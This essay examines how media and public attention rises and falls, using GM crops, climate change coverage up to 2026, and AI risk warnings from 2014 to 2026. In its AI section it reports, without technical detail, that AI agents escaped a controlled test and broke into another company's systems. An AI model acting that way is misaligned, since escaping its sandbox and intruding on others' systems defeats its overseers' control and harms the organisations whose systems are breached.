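Nisbet and Huge's main explanation is that supporters of GM crops won the argument about procedure before the public was paying attention. The 1986 policy required agencies to judge the finished product, regardless of how it was made. In reviewing a hormone that increases cows' milk production, the FDA then ruled that it could not consider social and economic effects. Opponents who worried about small farmers or corporate ownership of seeds therefore had few arguments regulators could act on. The press paid little attention to these decisions, which helped keep the number of participants small. With so few people involved, there was little conflict for the press to report.

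They support this with a comparison to stem cell research, which became a major political issue in 2001. The two newspapers published nearly 500 articles on it that year, and political and general reporters wrote 25 percent of them. Political conflict scored 1.02 on average, but did not exceed 0.63 in any period of GM crop coverage.

The evidence for the role of journalists is weaker than for that of the policy arena. Coverage of GM crops rose from 11 to 70 articles a year between the mid-1990s and 1998–99, although political and general reporters wrote only 1 percent of the later articles. Their stories scored 0.51 for conflict, hardly more than the 0.48 for all news stories, so assigning more of these reporters would have changed the tone very little. Political reporters' stories on stem cells scored 1.6. These reporters seem to have written about a political fight when there was one, and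 Congress and the White House had hardly fought over GM crops. Every year through 2005, Representative Dennis Kucinich introduced bills to require labels, and all of them failed.

Nisbet and Huge acknowledge that a test on one issue cannot show whether their model applies generally. They also counted articles only in American newspapers, so their explanation of the difference from Europe relies on other researchers' descriptions of European politics.

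### Europe after mad cow disease

In 1990, when many British cattle had bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", agriculture minister John Gummer fed a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter to show that British beef was safe. In March 1996 the government reversed its assurances, saying that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. By about 2005, 137 British citizens had died of it, according to Ansell and Vogel's *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety*. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe within months of this announcement.

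BSE, though unrelated to genetic engineering, gave people a reason to doubt officials who said a new food was safe. In *More than a Food Fight*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the policy scholar Julia Moore blamed BSE more than any other event for European distrust of science. A scientist then claimed on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and Prince Charles declared his opposition. *GM Foods* (Birks, 2000) describes how sensational British headlines peaked over ten days in February 1999 and major retailers refused to stock GM products.

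The European Union had already stopped approving GM products. According to the Transparency Policy Project, it approved none between 1998 and May 2004, although no law required the halt. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* dates the halt from 1999, probably because several governments announced that year that they would block new approvals. Five of the 15 member states still opposed ending the halt when new rules were under discussion.

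The European law that followed was much stricter than American law. It required companies to label GM products and trace them from farm to shop, whereas American regulators proposed only voluntary labeling guidelines. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law also covered plants made with newer gene-editing techniques, even though these techniques can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species.

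That part of the law is now changing. The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of Legislative Acts Following the European Parliament's Second Reading* (2026) records that Parliament approved a new regulation on gene-edited plants without amendment on 17 June 2026, despite objections from the Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments that the matter belonged to national governments. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, so the old rules bind growers until then.

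The regulation creates two categories of plants. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* says that plants in the first, which are equivalent to conventionally bred ones, will be exempt from GM law once authorities have verified their status. Plants in the second remain under stricter controls. Organic farmers may use neither, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic*. By judging the final plant, the regulation brings Europe closer to the American approach of 1986. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the older law, however, so the strict rules have outlasted the headlines of 1999 by more than twenty years.

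### Trust, venues and opponents

Americans ate far more genetically modified (GM) food than Europeans did, but argued about it less. In 2000 more than half of American soybeans and a quarter of American corn came from GM seed, and at least 60 percent of processed foods in the United States contained GM material. The properties of the technology therefore cannot by themselves explain why Europeans paid it more attention.

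Lynch and Vogel point out in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* that research from the 1980s found American politics more confrontational about technological risks than European politics, with less trust in officials. The positions had reversed by the late 1990s, so a permanent difference in national character does not explain the difference in attention either, and a good explanation has to include something that changed.

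*The “Trust Gap” Hypothesis* (Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen, 2003) compared a 1999 European survey with a matching American telephone survey from 2000. Knowledge and education were only weakly related to support for biotechnology. The difference between the continents seemed to reflect how much more people trusted some of the institutions involved than others. This counts against the common view that Europeans objected because they understood less science. But the surveys took place after the controversy had peaked in Britain, so the dispute itself may have caused some of the distrust.

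That distrust had different effects in America and Europe because opponents had different venues for acting on it. Americans who distrusted the FDA had little chance of changing its decisions, since the agency considered only health and environmental risks. In Europe, consumer, labour and environmental groups had a larger part in decisions, and a few national governments could hold up approvals for the whole EU. Opponents could also succeed through supermarkets, which could remove a product without waiting for any government.

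Both continents had organised opponents, so their existence alone explains little. The industries they opposed differed more. According to figures that Just Food reported from another paper by Lynch and Vogel, American biotechnology companies employed about 153,000 people in the mid-1990s, compared with 39,000 in the EU. European politicians therefore put fewer jobs at risk by opposing the industry. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed.

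### The two publics had different food scares

One objection to the comparison is that Europeans had just been through a crisis over mad cow disease (BSE) and Americans had not. Aldy and Viscusi (2013), in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*, conclude that British policy on BSE undermined public trust, whereas the disease never became a major problem in the United States. If BSE had struck American cattle first, Americans might have rejected GM food despite their agencies.

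An earlier scare appears to have had a similar effect on Britain's response to recombinant DNA. In March 1973 smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people. Peterson reports that public support for the scientists' moratorium the following year was even stronger in Britain than in the United States, and that Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments that American scientists had only agreed to postpone.

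The timing suggests that BSE alone was not enough to turn Europeans against GM food. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled purée from GM tomatoes in early 1996, and it sold well for more than two years after the government's announcement about beef. BSE's spread to Germany in late 2000 deepened doubts about GM food, as the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Has New Beef With Biotech Foods* (2001) reported, but by then approvals had been stalled for two years.

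People also opposed genetic engineering in a country that had found no infected cattle of its own. In 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against it, four years before Austria found its first case of BSE. But Austrians had read about British beef, so their example only weakens the objection.

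## Climate change: repeated peaks in news coverage since the 1980s

GM crops had only one large surge of American newspaper coverage, so they can't show whether surges repeat. Climate change has had at least three, in the late 1980s, from 2007 to 2009, and from 2019 to 2023. During the second surge, Finland's main newspaper, *Helsingin Sanomat*, covered climate change more intensely than at any other time between 1990 and 2014. The philosopher Leena Vilkka had written in the same newspaper in 2006 that climate change was a passing trend and would soon vanish from public debate.

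### The first wave and Downs's mechanism

In June 1988, during a severe American drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had already begun. Coverage climbed, then fell in the early 1990s. Katherine McComas and James Shanahan studied this wave in *Telling Stories About Global Climate Change* (1999), recording the number and content of articles that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published between 1980 and 1995. While coverage was rising, danger and its consequences were most prominent. Disputes among scientists became more prominent once coverage levelled off near its height. The cost of dealing with warming received more space at the height and during the decline.

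This comes close to a direct test of Downs's mechanism. A count of stories can show that coverage rose and fell but not why, and many theories predict a rise and fall. Downs also predicted that alarm would come first and the discovery of the cost later, and the articles could easily have shown a different order.

But cost stories can accompany a decline without causing it. The Gulf War and a recession were also taking up news space in the same years. Governments were negotiating the climate treaty they signed in 1992, so reporters had to write about costs whether or not readers were losing interest. Companies that opposed limits on emissions also had good reason to emphasise both cost and scientific doubt. Downs thought the public would gradually realise what a solution required, but in this case much of the message about costs may have come from organised opponents. The themes of two newspapers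 also don't show what their readers were thinking.

Later Finnish coverage suggests that attention can grow even as the subject shifts from danger to policy. Lyytimäki (2015), in *Prospects for environmental communication based on 25 years of newspaper coverage*, found that *Helsingin Sanomat* explained the greenhouse effect mainly in the early 1990s and moved towards the policy implications as the debate matured. Coverage reached a new high in 2007.

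### A rising trend or several cycles?

Holt and Barkemeyer (2012), in *Media coverage of sustainable development issues*, used 112 newspapers from around the world to compare attention cycles with punctuated equilibrium. Coverage of sustainability rose clearly over the two decades before their study. Climate change went through a series of attention cycles, while sustainable development moved up in steps and did not return to its earlier low levels, which is closer to punctuated equilibrium. Coverage of sustainable development may have stayed higher because the term had become routine in United Nations programmes and company reports, which appear whether or not there is a crisis.

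Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer (2013), in *Media attention for climate change around the world*, found that coverage rose between 1996 and 2010 in all 27 countries they studied, although the levels and rates of growth differed greatly. Coverage was especially high in carbon-dependent countries that had accepted emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Because coverage rose in so many countries, the politics of any one of them cannot explain the trend.

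The dates make this weaker evidence of a ratchet than it appears. The study period begins in the quiet years after the first wave and ends just after the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, when coverage reached one of its largest peaks. Suppose coverage is 10 in quiet years and 100 at a peak. A study that runs from a quiet year to near the peak will find a large increase even if coverage soon returns to 10. Establishing a ratchet requires comparing one quiet period with the next.

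Changes in vocabulary can also create a false trend. In the early 1990s *Helsingin Sanomat* used "greenhouse effect" or "greenhouse gas" almost three times as often as "climate change", and the terms became equally common only around 2000. A researcher who searched only for "climate change" would have mistaken part of this switch for growing attention. Lyytimäki searched for both sets of terms and still found two of Downs's cycles, one peaking in the late 1980s and the other between 2007 and 2009.

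Barkemeyer, Givry and Figge (2018), in *Trends and patterns in sustainability-related media coverage*, studied coverage of ten issues in 23 newspapers from five countries between 2000 and 2016. They borrowed a distinction from finance between price changes that reflect lasting information and noise that soon reverses. Changes in coverage of climate change, poverty and HIV/AIDS behaved mainly like information, while changes in coverage of the other seven issues behaved mainly like noise. Seasonal patterns were clearest in coverage of social and economic issues.

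A newspaper that usually prints 40 climate stories a month might print 60 after a major scientific report. If the extra 20 are noise, the best forecast for later months is 40 again, but if they are information, the forecast stays nearer 60. The result for climate change therefore counts against a quick return to a fixed baseline. But it does not establish a ratchet, because decreases in the same series can also last, and a series that wanders this way can look like a cycle.

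### Summits, weather and algae

Several of the largest peaks had obvious causes. Former vice-president Al Gore and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007, and UN climate summits were held in Copenhagen in 2009 and Glasgow in 2021. Governments set the dates of these summits in advance, so the diplomatic calendar explains some peaks in coverage without any appeal to boredom or discouragement.

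*What Drives Media Attention for Climate Change?* (2014) tested several influences on the monthly share of climate articles in two leading newspapers from each of Australia, Germany and India. According to *Media Coverage of Climate Change* (Barkemeyer, Figge and colleagues, 2017), severe weather helped explain coverage only in Germany, while "feedback", meaning what groups in society said in response to the problem or to events, mattered in all three countries. A spiral would produce this result, but groups may also respond directly to an event such as a summit, so the result does not show how much of the coverage resulted from earlier coverage.

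The clearest case of a lasting increase is in coverage of a less famous problem, eutrophication, which Lyytimäki also tracked. Eutrophication is the pollution of water by excess nutrients, which feeds blooms of blue-green algae. Coverage rose every summer, when the algae appear and there is little other domestic news, and fell every winter. After exceptionally large blooms in 1997, critics accused the authorities of being unprepared. The following year Finland set up a national network to monitor algae, and it has regularly sent journalists press releases ever since.

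Coverage of eutrophication increased after 1997, and Lyytimäki attributes part of the increase to the network. The share of eutrophication stories that mentioned blue-green algae also rose, from 24 percent in 1990–96 to 49 percent in 1997–2014. The possible effect of Superfund on American news about waste is harder to trace, because nobody has a comparable count. In Finland, a focusing event was followed by a new institution and then by a higher baseline of coverage. The word "cycle" needs care because coverage can go up and down with the seasons every year while its baseline rises and stays higher.

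### Which issues compete with climate change?

When one issue displaces another, as Downs expected, researchers call it "crowding out". Related issues can instead draw attention to each other. Barkemeyer, Givry and Figge found that growing coverage of climate change "crowded in" biodiversity and cleaner technologies, which also received more attention. This could happen because an editor who hires a reporter to cover a climate summit can then assign that reporter stories about forests. However, part of the increase may come from how articles are counted, since an article about forests and warming can match the search terms for both issues.

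The Swedish media researcher Monika Djerf-Pierre found a similar pattern over a much longer period, in environmental stories on the main news programme of Swedish public television from 1961 to 2010. When one kind of environmental problem received more attention, the others tended to receive more too. In related work, she found that news about the economy and armed conflicts crowded out environmental issues in times of crisis. Downs was therefore right that issues compete, but environmental issues compete most strongly with non-environmental ones.

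Two other findings support this, though less directly. Barkemeyer, Figge and colleagues compared 113 newspapers in 41 countries in 2008 and found less climate coverage where unemployment trends were worse. National income per person made no clear difference. They studied only one year, so they cannot show that coverage fell within a country as people lost their jobs. In Britain, the BBC gave immigration only slightly more time than the environment in 2007 but six times as much by 2014, according to The Conversation. This could reflect more news about immigration, less about the environment, or both.

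Attention to several environmental issues can also decline at the same time. In 1988, the year of Sweden's "environmental election", the environment was at the top of the agenda for Swedish parties, voters and media. The University of Gothenburg's *Spirals of Attention. Environmental Journalism in the Swedish News Media* describes how public interest and coverage began to decline a few years later, and newsrooms around the country greatly reduced their environmental staff. Specialist reporters can keep the baseline level of coverage high only while editors employ them. Environmental coverage returned in the 2000s, led by climate change.

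### The fall since 2021

The best current record comes from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), a group of universities led from Colorado. Since 2004, it has counted articles in newspapers around the world that mention "climate change" or "global warming". MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) lists the ten years with the most coverage, which fall into two groups separated by nine quieter years.

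| Years | Rank among the 22 years from 2004 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2004–06 | All 11th or lower |
| 2007, 2008, 2009 | 5th, 9th, 6th |
| 2010–18 | All 11th or lower |
| 2019, 2020, 2021 | 4th, 8th, 1st |
| 2022, 2023, 2024 | 2nd, 3rd, 7th |
| 2025 | 10th |

The second group reached a higher peak and lasted more than twice as long as the first, which suggests a rising trend. But a ratchet would require more coverage in the quiet years after 2009 than in those before 2007, and the ranks do not show whether this was the case.

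Coverage in 2025 was 14 percent lower than in 2024 and 38 percent lower than in 2021. It was also lower than in 2020, when the pandemic pushed climate change out of the news, but still higher than in any year from 2010 to 2018, before the surge that began in 2019.

The monthly figures look worse. In December 2025, coverage was the lowest since August 2016 in Europe and since February 2018 in North America. Global coverage that month ranked 17th out of 22 Decembers. At least seven of the 16 Decembers with more coverage were in the 12 quieter years, outside the busier periods of 2007–09 and 2019–24. The comparison is a little unfair because many earlier climate summits took place partly or wholly in December, while the 2025 summit in Brazil ended in November.

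Coverage then stayed low. In January 2026 it was 42 percent below the previous January, according to MeCCO's *We hope for the best but we prepare for the worst* (2026), but fires in Los Angeles and a new American president had made January 2025 unusually busy. Coverage grew by 4 percent in April, 8 percent in May and 14 percent in June, when it was about 28 percent above its March level. MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026) reported that coverage over the first half of the year was still just under 32 percent lower than in the first half of 2025. If the whole year shows the same fall, coverage in 2026 will be about 42 percent of its 2021 level, which could erase what remained of the increase over the 2010s.

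The June figures are not quite consistent. MeCCO put world coverage 13 percent below June 2025, but reported declines of 28 to 65 percent in six of its seven regions and 2 percent in Oceania. Both can be right only if Oceania supplies more than half the world's articles. In either case, coverage fell by about a third over the half-year, since MeCCO's *We live in troubled times* (2026) reported a 35 percent decline for the five months before June.

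### Did attention fall, or just the count?

Mooney (2025), in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, warned against reading too much into a decline from an exceptional peak. The pandemic had delayed the Glasgow summit by a year, so the record coverage in 2021 may have partly reflected interest that built up during the delay. The communication researcher Mike Schäfer told him that coverage was still above its level before 2020, and that the count did not adjust for newspapers publishing fewer articles overall. MeCCO's ranking for 2025 has since put coverage below its 2019 level.

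His second point matters more, but the share of news coverage about the climate has also fallen sharply, which shrinking newsrooms cannot explain by themselves. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) used Media Cloud, an archive of online news, to calculate this share for American coverage. It fell from 1.9 percent in the first quarter of 2021 to 1.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

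Changing vocabulary could explain some of it. British articles about the government's "net zero" target, for example, sometimes mention neither of MeCCO's search terms. But Truthdig found that "climate crisis" had nearly disappeared as well, so journalists did not simply switch to stronger language.

Mooney first looked at data up to July 2025 and found a clear decline in coverage in Europe, North America and Oceania, but not in Africa, Asia or Latin America. By June 2026, coverage in every region was lower than a year earlier, though only slightly in Oceania.

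In CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026), Max Boykoff, who leads MeCCO, gave several reasons for the decline. President Trump's administration was producing a lot of competing news, media companies were cutting staff, and journalists were wary of a politicised subject. Editors may also have sensed that readers were tired of it. Only this last reason, which Boykoff offered as a possibility, closely resembles the boredom Downs described. The physical problem had not receded, since 2025 was the third warmest year on record.

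Some signs suggest that the decline is reinforcing itself. Summits usually produce a burst of American coverage, but in November 2025 the five leading newspapers published only 362 articles, fewer than in any other month that year except May. Mooney suspected fatigue, but reporters also had less to write about because the United States had sent no delegation to the summit. By March 2026 the *Washington Post* had made deep cuts to its climate team, as The Nation (2026) reported, so it will have fewer specialists to cover the next summit or heatwave.

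Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate polling, described a "spiral of climate silence" in June 2026. He said that about two-thirds of Americans were still worried about climate change but were hearing and talking about it less, and that some leaders of climate groups were advising others not to mention it. This resembles Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence, but Leiserowitz's evidence is a few conversations, and he also blamed the Iran war for making climate change a lower priority for voters. The recovery in the spring shows that outside events still mattered. European coverage rose by 26 percent in June as Britain and France broke temperature records, but by MeCCO's regional figures it was still 34 percent below the previous June.

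## Artificial intelligence: public attention to its risks from 2014 to 2026

While newspapers were cutting their coverage of climate change in 2026, Americans were paying more attention to the dangers of AI. This was at least the third wave of public warnings about AI in twelve years. These waves are harder to measure than those for climate change because the available counts of news stories and searches cover short periods and are based on different definitions of the danger.

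### Three waves of warnings

The first wave began in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines more capable than people could escape human control. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings that year. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme technological dangers, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI safe. The computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles, up to mid-2016, and found that coverage of AI had grown sharply since 2009. Worries about losing control of AI had become more common, though coverage was still more often hopeful than fearful.

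*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Nguyen in which 47 percent of news articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks. Mentions of risk were declining by 2020 and 2021. But Nguyen counted dangers such as surveillance and biased data, so the decline does not show how quickly interest in Bostrom's warning faded.

The second wave built up over eleven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and eight days later the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months. On 29 March the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that AI development should stop altogether. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in early May and warned of AI's dangers. On 30 May he joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence statement that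 called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Google searches about AI as a threat to human survival rose quickly that spring and had fallen back towards their usual level by late 2023. Yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Both findings can be right, because the first compares searches on each topic only with past searches on that topic, so a jump from 2 to 10 looks as large as one from 200 to 1,000. The smaller jump would be hard to see on a chart that also shows a much more popular search.

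In 2024 and 2025 the public reacted more to dangers other than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no searches for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The evidence that attention fell therefore concerns extinction, and a count of all stories about harm from AI might have shown no fall.

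In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and leaders of the largest AI companies called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 69 percent said they had followed the news about the call for a slowdown. This is a generous measure of attention, because someone who had only glanced at a headline could truthfully say yes.

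People give AI much less importance when they rank it against other problems. The Seismic Foundation, the campaign group Trippenbach works for, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. As Gallup's and Shor's figures showed, AI also ranked low in the United States in 2026, even after Coxon's resignation. The September surge could therefore be very large compared with past attention to AI and still leave AI far behind the economy.

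### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many researchers objected in 2023 that talk of extinction was diverting attention from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and lost jobs. A *Nature* editorial made this argument that June. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said such talk shifted money and legislators' attention away from these harms. Others replied that people could worry about both, but few on either side offered data.

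One analysis in late 2023 used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, and several critics and organisations concerned with present harms. The model adjusted for general interest in AI, which can raise all of these searches at once. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about AI ethics by 0.1. But searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, and those for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the industry, by 0.4. The estimates for the other ten topics were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

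These estimates are reliable only if nothing apart from general interest in AI affected both sides at once, and a new product or a lawsuit easily could. The model also found an effect of just 0.1 on searches for Yudkowsky, although his article was part of the wave. A model that barely detected that connection might also miss displacement. The simpler comparison is more persuasive. Searches about copyright and AI ethics were higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before it, so any displacement was weaker than whatever was increasing those searches.

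Funding did not obviously shift away from work on present harms either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its previous grant, from 2021. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have been planning this one before the extinction statement.

Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and kept the 74 articles that were really about AI. Thirty-one argued mainly about a short-term risk, 11 about a long-term or hypothetical one, and 32 about no risk. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, articles on short-term risks increased most, while those on long-term risks rose only modestly. Politicians wrote 14 of the articles and campaign groups ten, but none of these, and none by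 computer scientists, concerned long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk.

Two of the articles suggest how a warning about extinction can draw attention to present harms. On 18 February 2023 *Göteborgs-Posten* printed one that warned of extinction and accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it printed one about present harms, titled (in translation) "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the Swedish study, also co-wrote this second article, so a colleague classified it. The second article may have been a reply to the first.

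*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described harms from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7 percent covered existential risks, half covered societal risks such as job losses and election deception, and a third covered legal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. These shares are rough, because a language model sorted the harms and a check found that it had put about one in seven into a plainly wrong category. Even if every article about existential risks had replaced one about a present harm, they would have displaced about one article in 14.

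Buolamwini was also worried about legislators, whose attention these figures don't measure. The signs from policymakers were mixed. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 dealt at length with bias, privacy and jobs, but most of the risk sessions at Britain's AI summit the following month concerned extreme dangers. Among the press and the public, attention to AI risks seems to behave more like attention to environmental problems, where concern about one has tended to raise concern about related ones.

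### What happened to concern during the ebb

If concern followed attention, it should have jumped in 2023, fallen over the next two years and risen again in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives six years of answers to the same Pew Research Center question, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives a shorter series on whether AI does more harm than good. The table shows the percentage who gave the negative answer, with a dash where the reports give no figure.

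| Answer and group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, all adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| More concerned than excited, ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| More concerned than excited, ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| More harm than good, all adults | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| More harm than good, ages 18–29 | – | – | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |

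In Pew's series, concern rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then hardly moved. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise report that concern about losing control of AI held at around 60 percent in various polls. Gallup's figure, however, fell nine points between 2023 and 2025 and then recovered almost completely.

Part of the explanation is that the views of younger and older people moved in opposite directions. In both series, adults under 30 were more negative in 2025 than in 2023. The fall in Gallup's total must therefore have come from older people, and Pew also found concern declining among those aged 50 and over. Neither change is visible in Pew's total, which stayed steady. Perhaps older Americans were getting used to AI, as Baruch had expected people to get used to the atomic bomb, while younger ones were encountering it at school and while looking for work.

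Downs's theory is about attention, so steady concern does not refute it, just as it did not in the case of pollution in the 1970s. But Pew's figures count against a version of the cycle in which people lose interest because they decide the danger was exaggerated. That may have happened among older people, but not in the population as a whole. Concern about AI looks more like a step than a cycle, since it rose once and stayed up.

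In 2023 many people were hearing about the dangers of AI for the first time. By the summer of 2026 half the country was already more concerned than excited about AI, so an incident or a resignation could start a new surge of attention just by giving them a reason to talk about the danger, without having to persuade them of it first.

### Concern rose before the surge of September 2026

Much of the increase in concern in 2026 came before the news about the break-in. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that growing numbers of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives and education. Pew ran its survey in June. Semafor reported Gallup's results in July, so Gallup probably finished its interviews before OpenAI's disclosure.

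Polls that repeated a question over the summer found little further change. On 30 September a new edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest figure since it first asked the question in March. But each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the three-point rise is within the margin for the difference between them, which is about four points.

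Opinion on the pace of AI development did not clearly shift either. In a Fox News poll from January, 59 percent said AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May, and a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64 percent in late September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The pollsters asked slightly different questions, so the rise and fall may not reflect a real change in opinion, but a large shift after the summer should have been visible.

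Other figures do not show an increase, even though they look like one. Quinnipiac found in September that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but a single poll cannot show a trend. YouGov's results cannot be compared directly because its questions changed. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 36 percent thought the drawbacks of AI for society outweighed the benefits, while almost a fifth said they did not know. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47 percent expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative.

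In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI had entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of fears for the first time. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Czego boją się Amerykanie bardziej niż AI?* noted that AI could not have ranked in earlier years because Chapman had not asked about it. Fear that AI would harm politics ranked third and fear that it would harm the economy ranked seventh, but the two were only about two percentage points apart, with a margin of error of nearly four.

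### Competing explanations for 2026

Any explanation has to account for both a gradual rise in concern that began before the summer and a sudden rise in attention in September.

The break-in is an obvious candidate for the focusing event. It was sudden, did real damage, and gave a concrete example of an abstract warning. But OpenAI disclosed it during the summer, and AI risk became a national political issue only in September. A focusing event often needs people who are ready to use it, and Coxon and the company leaders may have been those people.

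Fear of losing work fits the gradual rise better. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. McClain and Park found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Their figures by age allow a rough test. If fear for jobs was driving concern about AI, the age groups in which that fear grew most should also have become most concerned.

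| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–26 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The order is the same in both columns, but there are only four groups. The influence could also run the other way, because people who come to dislike AI may expect worse of it in every respect. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it on other questions. The direction of influence is unclear there too.

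Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, have provoked a different kind of opposition. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published by Gallup in May, reported that seven in ten Americans opposed building one near them, and that 48 percent of all Americans were strongly opposed. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their main worry, while 21 percent named job losses. Neighbours can protest at a proposed site and local boards can vote on it, so data centres produce news about AI even in weeks without an incident or a new warning. Some of these protests have little to do with the risks of the technology. A farmer who objects to the noise may support AI itself, but a search for stories about opposition to AI will still count him.

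The warnings from inside the industry fit the date of the surge best. Readers cannot easily dismiss the danger as an outsider's fantasy when companies ask for their own product to be developed more slowly. But the heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement in 2023, and attention still faded within months, so if the response in 2026 lasts longer, the warnings alone cannot explain why. The 2026 warnings may have been more convincing because they came after a summer in which agents had escaped a test.

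Finally, coverage may have led to more coverage. Polls are a small example, because pollsters choose subjects that are in the news and their results then become news. CBS, Reuters/Ipsos, YouGov and the Associated Press all interviewed Americans about AI between 16 and 28 September, and Quinnipiac published a poll two days later. The Associated Press poll led to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But such links may explain only a little of the surge, because reporters were also responding to resignations, company statements and an election campaign in the same weeks.

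By calling the surge a "preference cascade", thezvi suggested that people who already worried had begun to say so in public. This account predicts steady poll answers and a burst of conversation. But Americans had told pollsters about their worries for years, so most had probably been busy with other things rather than afraid to speak. The officials and researchers who worked on AI risked more by speaking.

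The same person often combines these explanations. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries, and then brought up the film *Terminator*. His interview would count as one story, whichever fear had led him to agree to it.

The parties also seem to have been moving apart. In YouGov's May poll, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too fast. In the later Associated Press survey, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. President Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him, although differences between the pollsters could explain part of the change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that in late September 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans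 called AI's risks very serious. If this continues, more attention could leave average concern unchanged, because growing worry in one party would offset shrinking worry in the other.

### Do warnings of extinction mobilise people?

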